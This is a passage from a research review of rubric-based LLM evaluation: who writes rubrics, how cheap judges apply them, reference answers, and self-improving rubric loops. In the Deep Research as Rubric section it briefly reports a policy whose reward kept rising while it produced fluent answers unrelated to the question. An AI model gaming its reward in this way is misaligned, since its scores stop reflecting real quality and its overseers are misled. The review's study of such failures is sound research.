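These results don't show how much the writer's strength matters, because every model in the controlled table judges with rubrics it wrote itself. GPT-4o-mini trails Gemini-3-Pro by 13.7 points when each uses its own rubrics. It still trails by 9.1 points when both use the same human rubrics, a difference that can only come from judging, so judging may account for most of the 13.7-point gap.

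*From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, November 2026) separated the role of rubric writer from that of judge. Three successive versions of a Qwen model wrote the rubrics, and the same judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, used them on 230 RubricBench pairs set aside for testing. The researchers ran each condition three times and averaged the results. The last column gives the judge's accuracy when the writer also had help from RubricDuo, their system for reusing old human rubrics.

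| Writer | Recall | Precision | F1 | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy with RubricDuo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-flash | 34% | 36% | 34 | 45.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.7-flash | 40% | 41% | 39 | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53% | 29% | 36 | 54.9% | 55.9% |
| No rubric | – | – | – | 47.0% | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | – | 75.1% | – |

The writer clearly matters here. The difference between 3.5 and 3.7 is no larger than the variation between runs, but moving from 3.7 to 3.8 adds nearly eight points. The judge did about as well without a rubric as with one from either of the two older writers. With a sample of 230 pairs, each figure is uncertain by several points, but the comparison between writers is more reliable because they were all tested on the same pairs.

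Rubrics from the best model writer still fall 20 points short of human-written ones. They close only 28% of the gap between no rubric and a human-written one.

Recall and accuracy rise together in the table, while precision drops sharply at the last step. The ratio of recall to precision is a rough measure of length, and it suggests that Qwen3.8-flash wrote nearly twice as many criteria as the human annotators, while the older versions wrote about as many as the annotators. The extra criteria seem to have done little harm, possibly because a superfluous criterion doesn't affect which response wins if both meet it or both fail it. A missing criterion matters whenever it is the one that separates the two responses.

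It is also unclear what "strength" means here, since Qwen3.8-flash may know more than its predecessors or may just be more thorough. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that thoroughness matters a lot. The researchers took 700 prompts in medicine, finance, law and research for which experts had written rubrics, and had the same Qwen judge score eight responses to each prompt, once with the expert rubric and once with a model's. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is the same order and 0 is no relationship. Among general-purpose models, GPT-5.2's rubrics scored 0.43, DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.28 and those of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B 0.15, so stronger writers did better here too. But a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had trained specifically to write rubrics also scored 0.43, with rubrics nearly twice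 as long as GPT-5.2's. Its training began with about 207,000 machine-written rubrics, so it may have gained knowledge as well as become more thorough.

### Borrowing from old human rubrics

RubricDuo raises the weakest writer's score from 45.5% to 55.0%, matching Qwen3.8-flash on its own. It uses 917 RubricBench prompts and their human-written rubrics, none of which are in the test set.

A rubric writer can be shown rubrics from similar past prompts, but the most similar prompt may not have the most useful rubric. Deng and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a hotel room for two nights at no more than $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The most similar past prompt is about a hotel with a limit of $300 *per night*, so its rubric contains the wrong limit and no item about fees. A rubric for a restaurant booking is more useful here because it requires the total to include the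 service charge.

RubricDuo therefore indexes past criteria by what they check. A language model labels each one with the requirements behind it, such as keeping to a budget, and groups requirements that recur across prompts. For a new prompt, the system picks out the relevant requirements, retrieves similar past cases and has the writer draft a rubric from both. For each criterion in the draft, it then looks up past criteria that check the same requirement, whatever their topic, and the writer adopts any details that apply.

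With help from the old rubrics, the three writers end up within three points of each other, and the strongest gains only one point. The old rubrics seem to provide much the same thing as a stronger writer does, namely reminders of what to check. A developer with a modest model and a store of expert rubrics may therefore not need a better model. But even with this help, the model-written rubrics reach only about 55%, which is 20 points below rubrics that people wrote for the specific prompt.

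Some of the gain could come from imitating one team's habits, since the same annotators wrote the old and new rubrics. Deng and colleagues tested this by using the RubricBench collection to write rubrics for HealthBench conversations. The share of pairs in which the better response scored higher rose from 41.4% to 47.9%, so at least part of the benefit carries over. With old HealthBench rubrics, the share reached 52.0%, close to the 56.1% for the physicians' own rubrics.

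Rubrics from similar conversations can help a model write more specific medical criteria. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, give the example of a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery, who asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord slips out first, and deducts points for recommending manoeuvres she can't perform on herself. Qwen3-14B, working from the prompt alone, wrote sensible criteria that nearly any competent answer would meet, such as providing clear steps for contacting emergency services. When it was also given rubrics from similar conversations, its own became more specific, and the correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the physicians' rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Its rubrics also became more repetitive, with some points appearing twice, once as a reward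 and once as a penalty.

### Are human rubrics the right standard?

Similarity to the human rubric, which recall, precision and F1 treat as the ideal, is a poor guide to a rubric's usefulness. A criterion can help tell two responses apart even if no annotator thought of it. In the table of writers above, F1 is three points lower for Qwen3.8-flash than for Qwen3.7-flash, but accuracy is eight points higher. Deng and colleagues also tested CaRG, a method that selects from a pool of general dimensions. With Qwen3.7-flash as the writer, CaRG's rubrics had a lower F1 than those the model wrote unaided (35.5 against 39.1) but made the judge more accurate (50.9% against 47.1%).

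Rewarding a model for writing rubrics that resemble human ones can make the scores from the two agree less. Dhole and Agichtein trained Qwen3-14B with a reward based partly on similarity to the physicians' criteria. Its rubrics became more like the physicians', but the correlation between scores from the two sets of rubrics fell from 0.43 to 0.33.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, propose comparing rubrics by how they score responses instead of by their content. They alter a response so that it scores better or worse on one rubric, then check whether its score on the other moves the same way. Changes that made a response worse carried over between expert and model-written rubrics, but changes that made it better often did not. This suggests that a model-written rubric is safer for detecting that a system has deteriorated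 than for confirming that it has improved, which matters if a developer plans to train a system to score well on it.

Accuracy on RubricBench is a better measure than F1 because it doesn't depend on the wording of anyone's criteria. Rubrics that Sun and colleagues learned from preference labels were nearly as accurate as human-written ones, at 82.8% and 83.1% respectively.

Human rubrics also contain mistakes. One RubricBench prompt asks for a polite email saying that the user has no partners yet and will follow up later. The human rubric rewards completeness, so it favours a long reply full of topics nobody raised over the short one that people preferred. In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that the expert rubrics in one benchmark list many facts the question doesn't ask for. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found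 that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. But their "expert panel" was GPT-5.5 playing five specialists, so the result shows that a model disagreed with human experts, not necessarily that the experts were wrong.

RubricBench could not settle that kind of disagreement, because it counts a verdict as correct when it matches a human preference. A model whose rubric caught an error that people had missed would lose a point. This matters little for the present prompts, since the two graders reached 92% and people can evidently judge them well. It would matter much more for a long proof or a large program that no annotator could follow, because the preference labels and the human rubrics would both be unreliable.

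## Exam marking: one strong model prepares the rubric, cheaper models apply it

Judges that did badly on RubricBench with their own rubrics did well with human-written ones, so applying a rubric seems much easier than writing one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used national examinations from Taiwan to test whether cheap models can do all the marking once a strong model has prepared the rubric.

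GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, read the published exam files once and extracted each question with its rubric, meaning the official answer plus any criteria and mark levels the examining board had published. Lin chose 24 open-ended questions from eight subjects, including short answers, essays and drawings. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions, describing their drawings in words. Both models ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model works before it answers.

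The same six configurations then served as judges. Each marked the six answer sheets and two that Lin had made, one blank and one with the official answers. Over three rounds of marking, the six judges gave 3,456 grades for 24 questions on eight sheets.

The blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. These checks would catch a broken judge, but they are easy to pass. A judge given the official answer only needs to recognise the same text, which is much simpler than marking a half-right answer.

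### How much the choice of judge matters

Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The first term is the variance between answers, the second is the variance between lenient and strict judges, and the third covers all other disagreement, such as one judge being unusually generous to one particular answer. An ICC of 1 means it makes no difference who marks the exam, and an ICC of 0 means the marks carry no information about the answers.

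The ICC can also fall because the answers are closer in quality, even if judges disagree no more than before. Suppose the typical disagreement is 0.05 of full marks and the judges are equally lenient overall. If the answers' marks have a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0025), or 0.94. If the standard deviation is only 0.04, the ICC is 0.39.

For a single round of marking by the six judges, the ICC was 0.922 (95% confidence interval 0.815 to 0.966). When Lin averaged each judge's three rounds to remove most of the random variation, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in marks, and differences in the judges' overall leniency explained 0.2%.

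Reasoning effort made a large difference to one test-taker's score but almost none to the judges' marks. Luna's exam score rose from 0.790 of full marks at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, a gain of 0.143 before rounding. More effort from a judge changed the marks it gave by at most 0.006 on average. In the first round alone, the average marks Luna gave as a judge differed by 0.016 between low and medium effort, about a ninth of the effect on its exam score. Sonnet scored about the same at every effort level, so only Luna's scores provide evidence that these questions can be used to detect a difference in ability.

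The judges showed little sign of two biases common among model judges, a preference for long answers and a preference for answers from their own model family. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's, but their average score was only slightly higher, at 0.875 against 0.868. Luna's judges scored Sonnet's answers 0.012 higher than Luna's answers, while Sonnet's judges scored them 0.003 higher.

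As a check, Lin had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 mark every sheet once at each of the three effort levels. Their marks differed from the cheap judges' consensus by 0.030 to 0.039, about as much as the cheap judges differed from one another. Lin's conclusion that "a more intelligent judge has nothing left to improve" goes too far, because accuracy was measured against the cheap judges' consensus. A frontier judge that caught a mistake all six had missed would have looked less accurate. Opus was the strictest of the twelve judges at every effort level, and without human marks we can't tell whether it was finding real errors or just marking more harshly.

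### Taking the rubric apart

Lin then had the six cheap judges re-mark all the answers to the twelve questions with the most detailed marking schemes, this time with less guidance. The last column below shows how far apart the judges placed the test-takers, relative to how far apart they placed them with the full rubric.

| What the judge had besides the question | ICC | Median spread between test-takers |
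|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and mark levels | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Nothing | 0.628 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability and raised the average mark by only 0.016. Removing the official answer as well inflated marks by 0.074. The judges also began to mark down some of the official answers on the constructed sheet, which now averaged 0.957.

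The judge's effort also mattered more without the official answer. Luna's marks then differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort, an improvement twice as large as when Luna had the answer.

Without the official answer, the spread between test-takers stayed at 108% and 102% of its original size on a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves. It fell to between 30% and 36% on questions that a judge could only check against the official answer. A judge without that answer has to solve the question before marking it, so its own ability matters again.

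The evidence that criteria are redundant is weaker than it appears in the table. The spread figures come from only the five questions where the test-takers' answers clearly differed. Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the boards publish no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judge with no guidance. Those essays received nearly the same marks under every condition, and they can't show whether criteria help with prose. The evidence for redundancy is much stronger for questions with a definite answer.

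### Where the knowledge came from

Lin concludes that "Intelligence belongs at ingestion", meaning that a developer should spend money on the strong model that prepares the rubric. The experiment didn't test this, because GPT-5.6 Sol prepared every rubric and there were none from a weaker model to compare.

Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer, which Sol had copied from the examining boards' files. Six of the 24 questions came with no marking criteria, and for these Sol extracted at most a reference answer. The experiment therefore includes no rubric that a model wrote from its own knowledge. A much weaker model might have done as well if it could read the files accurately.

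A rubric can therefore depend on a good source without depending much on a strong writer. If a developer already has reliable answers, the writer only has to transcribe them carefully, and paying for a stronger model may gain very little. Without reliable answers, the writer has to solve the problems itself, and its strength matters a great deal. The medical experiment of Gunjal and colleagues falls between these two cases, because o3-mini had reference answers but still had to decide what to take from each one and how to weight it.

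In the exam study, then, the examiners rather than the model limit how good the grading can be. This approach is useful to a company with old exam papers or a file of solved cases, but much less useful to one that wants to grade work nobody has yet done well.

### Weak judges with good answers

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied the same division of labour with weaker judges and compared the judges' marks with human ones. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning. Three analysts marked each response correct or incorrect, and a single wrong step made it incorrect.

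Five of the models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with an answer they had written themselves, or with one that people had written and checked. The table shows their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last two columns cover only questions that the judge had answered incorrectly.

| Judge | No reference | Own answer | Human answer | Own answer, questions it got wrong | Human answer, questions it got wrong |
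|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Qwen, the smallest judge, agreed with the analysts more closely with the human answers (0.63) than GPT-4o did with its own (0.52). Having a human answer made the most difference on questions the judge couldn't answer. On these, GPT-4o did little better than chance with its own answer and very well with a human one, although the subset is small and its figures are uncertain by about 0.14 either way.

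The human answers have a slightly unfair advantage because the analysts were told to treat them as correct while marking, so a judge with the same answer was partly reproducing the procedure that created the labels. This probably explains only some of the gain, because answers that GPT-4o wrote and people then checked came closer to matching the human-written ones. A model can therefore write the answer key, as long as someone can tell whether it is right.

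Unchecked answer keys can contain many errors. Krumdick and colleagues examined 40 answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct calculation is ½ × |−3 − 3| = 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, calculated ½ × |3 − 3| = 0 and added that the three points lie on a line. A judge that follows this key will fail every correct response. In their tests, a subtly wrong key was sometimes worse than an unrelated one or none at all, though a judge occasionally detected the error and disregarded the key.

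Even with the same human answers, the judges ranged from 0.63 to 0.78, a much bigger difference than Lin found. One likely reason is that these judges date from 2024 and were far less capable than Luna or Sonnet 5. The analysts' standard also required judges to follow the working, not just compare final answers. The choice of judge may matter until all the models being considered can follow the working reliably.

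### When one answer is too few

An answer key works best when a question has one right answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a reference helped judges on single-answer questions but not when they looked for factual errors in news summaries. Their balanced accuracy on the summaries was 0.552 with only a correct reference summary and 0.565 without it, where 0.5 is chance. Giving them the reference alongside the original article removed 82% of the gain in precision that the article had brought, presumably because a good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out.

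Giving judges the article itself raised their scores far more than using a better judge did. In another of their tests, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the article, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

Factual questions can have the same problem when the key is incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers by reference answers alone wrongly rejected 66 and wrongly accepted only 5. A match with the key is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. Training with a reward based on such a key would push a policy away from some correct answers.

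### Smaller judges and human markers

No human marked the answers in Lin's study, so its high agreement could hide errors that all the judges share. Model judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench verdicts that a judge called Jev Noul got wrong. It found that three other language models repeated 55.8% of those errors, whereas independent judges would have repeated about 27.5%.

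*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) compares models' marks with those of human experts. Three experts at a time decided whether high-school students' explanations of their mathematics met a fixed criterion, which came with notes and sample answers. Over 2,100 such decisions, three small models matched the experts' majority verdict 88.2% to 91.7% of the time, and three large ones 91.0% to 92.9%. A stronger judge helped a little, although the best small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better than the full-size GPT-5.4. Passing Haiku's least confident decisions to Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly the same accuracy as using Opus alone (a kappa of 0.802 against 0.819) at 76% lower cost.

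Lin's cheapest judge was still a capable commercial model, so the study can't show how small a judge can be. Kafle, Vykopal and Švábenský (2026), in *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models*, tested much smaller judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on reports by 35 teams of cybersecurity students. The judges matched the instructors' marks 86% to 97% of the time on whether a report mentioned that the team had disabled a phishing site, but only 29% to 54% of the time on whether a security advisory had all the important sections with "meaningful content". A 120-billion-parameter model matched the instructors 40% of the time on the advisory criterion, so using a larger judge didn't solve the problem. That criterion allowed three possible marks instead of two, which makes agreement harder, but it also left the judge to decide what counts as meaningful.

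The same difficulty is worse with essays. Lin's judges scored the six test-takers' essays within 0.04 of one another, whatever guidance the judges had. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart. Human markers might not have settled which. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave one Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8, while three language models gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave it 1 objected that it never cited the decisive section of the law. The models also identified the omission but treated it as minor.

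## Rubrics made without a stronger model

In Lin's exam study, the judges relied on answers from the examining boards. A developer with no answer key and no stronger model can have a model look up what it doesn't know, or use records of which responses people preferred. Both approaches have produced useful rubrics, but most of the published methods still depend on a stronger model at some point.

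### A model that researches its own rubrics

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, treat writing a rubric as a research task. They first gave the task to GPT-5 and Gemini, then had the policy do it for itself in a repeating loop:

1. The model searches for information about a prompt for up to ten steps, using what it finds to choose the next query. Its instructions are to collect the facts a good answer needs, the points on which informed people disagree and the mistakes that models tend to make, without answering the prompt.
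2. It turns its findings into about ten yes-or-no constraints. Some require the response to make a particular point, and others forbid a particular error.
3. A judge applies the constraints, which all count equally, to the policy's responses, and the policy trains on the resulting scores.
4. After training on 1,000 prompts, the improved policy writes new rubrics for the same prompts, and the next round begins.

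The policy was an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table averages its scores on three tests of research and search, and on three multiple-choice exams with answer keys.

| Who wrote the training rubrics | Research tasks | Multiple-choice exams |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| Authors of existing datasets | 51.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
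| The policy, one round | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, two rounds | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The policy, three rounds | 49.4 | 73.0 |

On the research tasks, GPT-5's rubrics raised the score by 2.8 points, and three rounds of self-written rubrics by 1.0. On the exams, the self-written rubrics did at least as well as Gemini's and better than GPT-5's. The exams depend very little on search, so the gain there fits the idea that training brought out knowledge the policy already had.

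Each test used at most 400 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The three exam scores are within 1.6 points of each other, though Mei and colleagues describe their rise, dip and recovery as specialisation followed by rebalancing.

Most of the benefit came in the first round. The three-round policy had also received three times as much training, so the researchers retrained the starting model using only the third-round rubrics. It scored 49.7 on research tasks and 72.4 on exams, compared with 48.7 and 72.8 using the first-round rubrics. They conclude that the gains come from improving rubrics rather than from accumulated training. The extra training does seem to have added little, but the later rubrics were hardly better than the first ones.

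GPT-5's advantage on research tasks may come more from the length of its rubrics than from its knowledge. When the small policy wrote 40 to 50 constraints per prompt, one round of training led to scores of 50.6 on research tasks and 69.0 on exams, close to the 51.3 and 69.7 from GPT-5's rubrics. Length can't be the whole explanation, because rubrics with 15 to 25 constraints led to lower scores than short ones on both kinds of test. The length of GPT-5's rubrics is also unclear, since the paper gives their average as 24 constraints in one place and 11 in another.

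### Does the model's own reasoning limit the loop?

Mei and colleagues call this a self-improvement loop "bounded by the model's own reasoning capacity". Within that bound, a model with a search tool can still use facts it never learned, such as a dosage copied from a clinical guideline. But it has to find the right guideline, recognise whether it is out of date and see which details matter.

In one of their examples, a neurologist asks about preventing a stroke in a 72-year-old with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. The first-round rubric rewarded responses that recommended overlapping warfarin with a newer anticoagulant, which contradicts standard practice. The second-round rubric dropped this criterion and gave correct dosing rules for apixaban, one of the newer drugs, including when to halve the dose.

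One example can't establish the researchers' claim that training caused the correction. Rubrics from different rounds shared few words, so the model was largely writing a new rubric each time, and the search procedure changed after the first round. A second attempt might have fixed the error without any training, and other rubrics may have changed from right to wrong. The share of rubrics containing a numerical threshold rose from 4% to 40% over the three rounds, but nobody measured how many of the numbers were correct. A rubric requiring "≥780 mEq" of bicarbonate would count as "verifiable" whether or not that number was correct.

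The search was easier than it would be in practice, because the model searched a fixed collection of relevant documents. When the researchers had a policy trained on third-round rubrics search the live web instead, its score fell from 72.6 to 65.8 on one research test and from 39.9 to 31.7 on another. Those tests measured how well the policy answered questions, but finding evidence for a rubric would presumably be harder on the live web too. The researchers did not train a policy on rubrics written without search, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the outside evidence helped.

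The loop also had some help from a stronger model. Before the first round, the policy learned to use the search tool from 1,000 examples generated by Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size. The judge, which the paper doesn't name, may also have contributed knowledge of its own.

Performance collapsed when the researchers deliberately ran the loop for too long with a 30-billion-parameter model. The model's average on research tasks was 50.8, 51.3 and 51.1 in the first three rounds, then 22.7 in the fourth, and training failed in the fifth. If reasoning capacity were the limit, one would expect performance to level off instead. The average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over the first four rounds, even as the policy began to write fluent responses that had little to do with the question.

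One round before the collapse, the share of responses scoring either zero or nearly full marks jumped from 5% to 20%. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping when this share rises sharply, and running no more than three rounds without outside help, such as new rubrics from GPT-5. The practical limit therefore seems to be how long errors can build up in the reward before something outside the loop corrects them.

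### When a self-written rubric misleads the judge

Mei and colleagues did not test whether their rubrics gave a better reward than the same judge without a rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) made that comparison for evaluation, using pairs of responses in which the worse one is more polished. Most self-written rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the correct choice.

To find out whether the judges were ignoring the rubrics, the researchers had each model write five rubrics per pair and asked GPT-5 to rate them. The table gives the judges' accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one.

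| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

The judges were clearly following the rubrics. A random rubric makes little difference on average because the good and bad ones roughly cancel out. But the gain from good rubrics is probably overstated, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, and a developer choosing a rubric for a new pair wouldn't know which response was better.

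This is compatible with the gains from the research loop, because a rubric that can't separate two close responses may still separate a poor one from an adequate one, which may be enough to improve a small policy. Li and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4.1's rubrics identified preferred responses more accurately than Qwen3-8B's, but that training with them did not produce a better policy.

C2, short for "Cooperative yet Critical", trains the writer to produce better rubrics and the judge to reject bad ones. It starts with 5,000 pairs of responses and a label for each recording which response is better. The model writes 16 rubrics for each pair, and the researchers measure how each one changes the judge's leaning:

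$$m(r) = \log p(\text{preferred response} \mid r) - \log p(\text{other response} \mid r)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to each choice given rubric $r$. The margin $m(r)$ is positive if the judge gives the labelled answer the higher probability. For each pair, the method keeps the rubric that helps the judge most and the one that misleads it most. The writer learns to prefer the helpful rubric, and the judge learns to label a rubric helpful or misleading before giving its verdict. In use, the judge discards any rubric it labels misleading and judges without one.

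With this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, up from 75.6% with ordinary self-written rubrics and about the same as with rubrics from Qwen3-32B (78.4%). The weaker Tulu3-8B also improved, from 52.8% to 58.3%, but it still scored 12 points higher with rubrics from the stronger Qwen3-32B (70.4%).

Training the judge to be critical helped slightly more than training the writer. Qwen3-8B lost 2.3 points on three of the benchmarks without the critical judge and 1.5 without the trained writer. The critical judge is most useful when rubrics are bad. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%.

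### What preference labels add

A preference label records only which of two responses is better, but a weak rubric writer can infer a fact from the label and the responses together. Suppose one response recommends 150 mEq of bicarbonate and the other 780. The writer can see that the doses differ without knowing which is right. If the label favours the first response, the writer can add a criterion requiring about 150 mEq.

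A new question has no labelled pair, so only the more general lessons from old pairs carry over, such as checking whether the first correction should be partial. Support Vector Rubrics and Auto-Rubric both try to extract these lessons.

Sun and colleagues built Support Vector Rubrics from about 36,600 labelled pairs in a public dataset, HelpSteer3. An open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads each pair and proposes criteria that distinguish the better response from the worse one. After merging duplicates, the method has a bank of about 1,000 criteria. It then learns which criteria matter for which prompts, using this score for a pair of responses $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$:

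$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x,a,b)$$

The judge's verdict on criterion $i$ gives $z_i$, which is positive if the criterion favours $a$ and negative if it favours $b$. The weight $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to this prompt, which is zero for most criteria. Training adjusts $w$ and $\alpha$ so that $F$ is positive whenever people preferred $a$.

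The next round focuses on pairs that the method still gets wrong or barely gets right. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers that also depend on the cases nearest the boundary. For each of these pairs, GPT-OSS-120B writes new responses that are plausible but flawed, then proposes criteria that would catch the flaws. The bank is final after three rounds. For a new prompt, the method selects six criteria before the judge sees any response.

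With these criteria, five different judges averaged 80.6% on RubricBench, against 57.3% with rubrics they wrote themselves. Even GPT-4o-mini rose from 51.8% to 80.3%. GPT-OSS-120B is the most informative case because it wrote the criteria in both conditions. Its score rose from 59.0% with its own rubrics to 82.8% with the learned ones, and a stronger writer can't explain that gain.

The labels help the method find criteria, and help even more with weighting them. When the researchers asked the model what makes a good response, instead of what separates the two responses it was shown, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.5%. When they kept the learned selection of criteria but weighted all six equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only five points above the self-written rubrics.

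RubricBench's correct answers are human preferences, which gives a method trained on human preferences an advantage. That advantage can't fully explain the method's result, since a leading reward model (a model trained directly on preference labels to score responses) reached only 61.0%. The learned rubrics helped much less on three more general benchmarks, where GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.2% with them and 87.0% without any rubrics. With the learned rubrics, its accuracy on one set of safety questions fell from 83.3% to 72.4%.

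### How much can 70 labels teach?

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that uses far fewer labels. Qwen3-32B reads a labelled pair of responses and writes a rubric to explain the preference. A judge then applies the rubric to the pair. If the judge doesn't pick the preferred response, the model revises the rubric, up to ten times.

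The resulting criteria overlap a great deal, so the method selects a varied set. It represents the meaning of each criterion as a list of numbers, collects these lists as the columns of a matrix $E$, and looks for the set $R$ that maximises

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^\top E\right)$$

where $|R|$ is the number of criteria, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a fixed tolerance. This quantity is large when the criteria differ in meaning, and a near-copy of an existing criterion adds little or even lowers it. The method stopped after 70 pairs, when new criteria no longer helped, and organised about 60 of them under five headings. Every prompt gets the same rubric.

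This rubric raised a Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of judges, from 74.4% to 80.9%. But a generic grading prompt that used no labels raised it to 78.9%, so the 70 labels may account for only about two points of the gain.

Xie and colleagues also point out that a reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs scored lower, at 78.2%. That comparison makes the 70 labels look more effective than they were, because the untrained judge already averaged 81.8% across four benchmarks, close to the reward model's 82.0%.

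The rubric contains advice such as verifying names and dates, following the requested format and avoiding repetition. None of this is specialist knowledge, so the rubric can only help a judge use abilities it already has. Consistent with this, the weaker Llama-3.1-8B gained just 1.6 points from the same rubric, to 45.4%.

Qwen3-32B, a stronger model than the 8B judge, wrote the rubric behind that judge's main result. The same rubric raised Qwen3-32B's own accuracy from 75.6% to 82.3%, which is better evidence that labels can replace a stronger model. Claude 4 Sonnet, the strongest judge among the models tested as writers, wrote rubrics that helped other judges less than Qwen3-32B's did.

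The source of the labels also made little difference. The 8B judge averaged 84.6% with a rubric learned from HelpSteer3, which people labelled, and 84.4% with one learned from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored. Kawabata and Sugawara trained C2 on UltraFeedback, so it avoids a stronger model's rubrics but still learns from a stronger model's preferences. Support Vector Rubrics is arguably more independent of stronger models, although it relies on many thousands of human judgments.

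### Small writers that learn from a larger model

A developer can also use a larger model once, to train a small rubric writer. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-32B to write rubrics for 19,000 creative and professional writing tasks. For each task, the model listed 15 to 20 qualities that might matter, reduced them to five to eight, and described what each score would mean. The researchers then trained RubricGen-4B, a model an eighth of the size, to produce the finished rubric directly from the task.

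In a test of RubricGen-4B, other models revised their drafts using feedback based on its rubrics. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's revised texts scored 0.864 out of 1 on WritingBench, compared with 0.849 when the rubrics came from the much larger Kimi-K2 and 0.838 when they were human-curated. But LongCat-Flash-Chat did best with the human-curated rubrics.

Rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in stages worked much better than those it wrote in a single step. A four-billion-parameter policy scored 0.863 on WritingBench when trained with the staged rubrics and 0.766 when trained with the single-step ones. Before reinforcement learning, the single-step rubrics were no better than none (0.719 against 0.725). A strong model may therefore be able to identify what a good response needs but leave much of it out of the rubric unless the procedure elicits it.

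The policy trained with the staged rubrics also outscored Qwen3-32B (0.788), which had written the policy's training rubrics, supplied its example answers and graded its responses. This suggests that a policy can do better than its rubric writer, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the policy received a rubric from RubricGen-4B as guidance with every task, while Qwen3-32B received only the task.

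ROPD draws on a larger model's knowledge by using it as a teacher and comparing its answers with a student's. The criteria come from the differences, so the rubric focuses on what the student is missing. If the student's answer already includes everything in the teacher's, the student can't learn anything more from the comparison.

The table lists where each method gets the information its rubric writer lacked, and whether a stronger model provided that information or any other help.

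| Method | Source of the missing information | Help from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research as Rubric | Documents found by search | Qwen3-32B showed the policy how to use the search tool |
| C2 | 5,000 preference labels | GPT-4 supplied the labels |
| Support Vector Rubrics | About 36,600 human preference labels | None when GPT-OSS-120B is also the judge |
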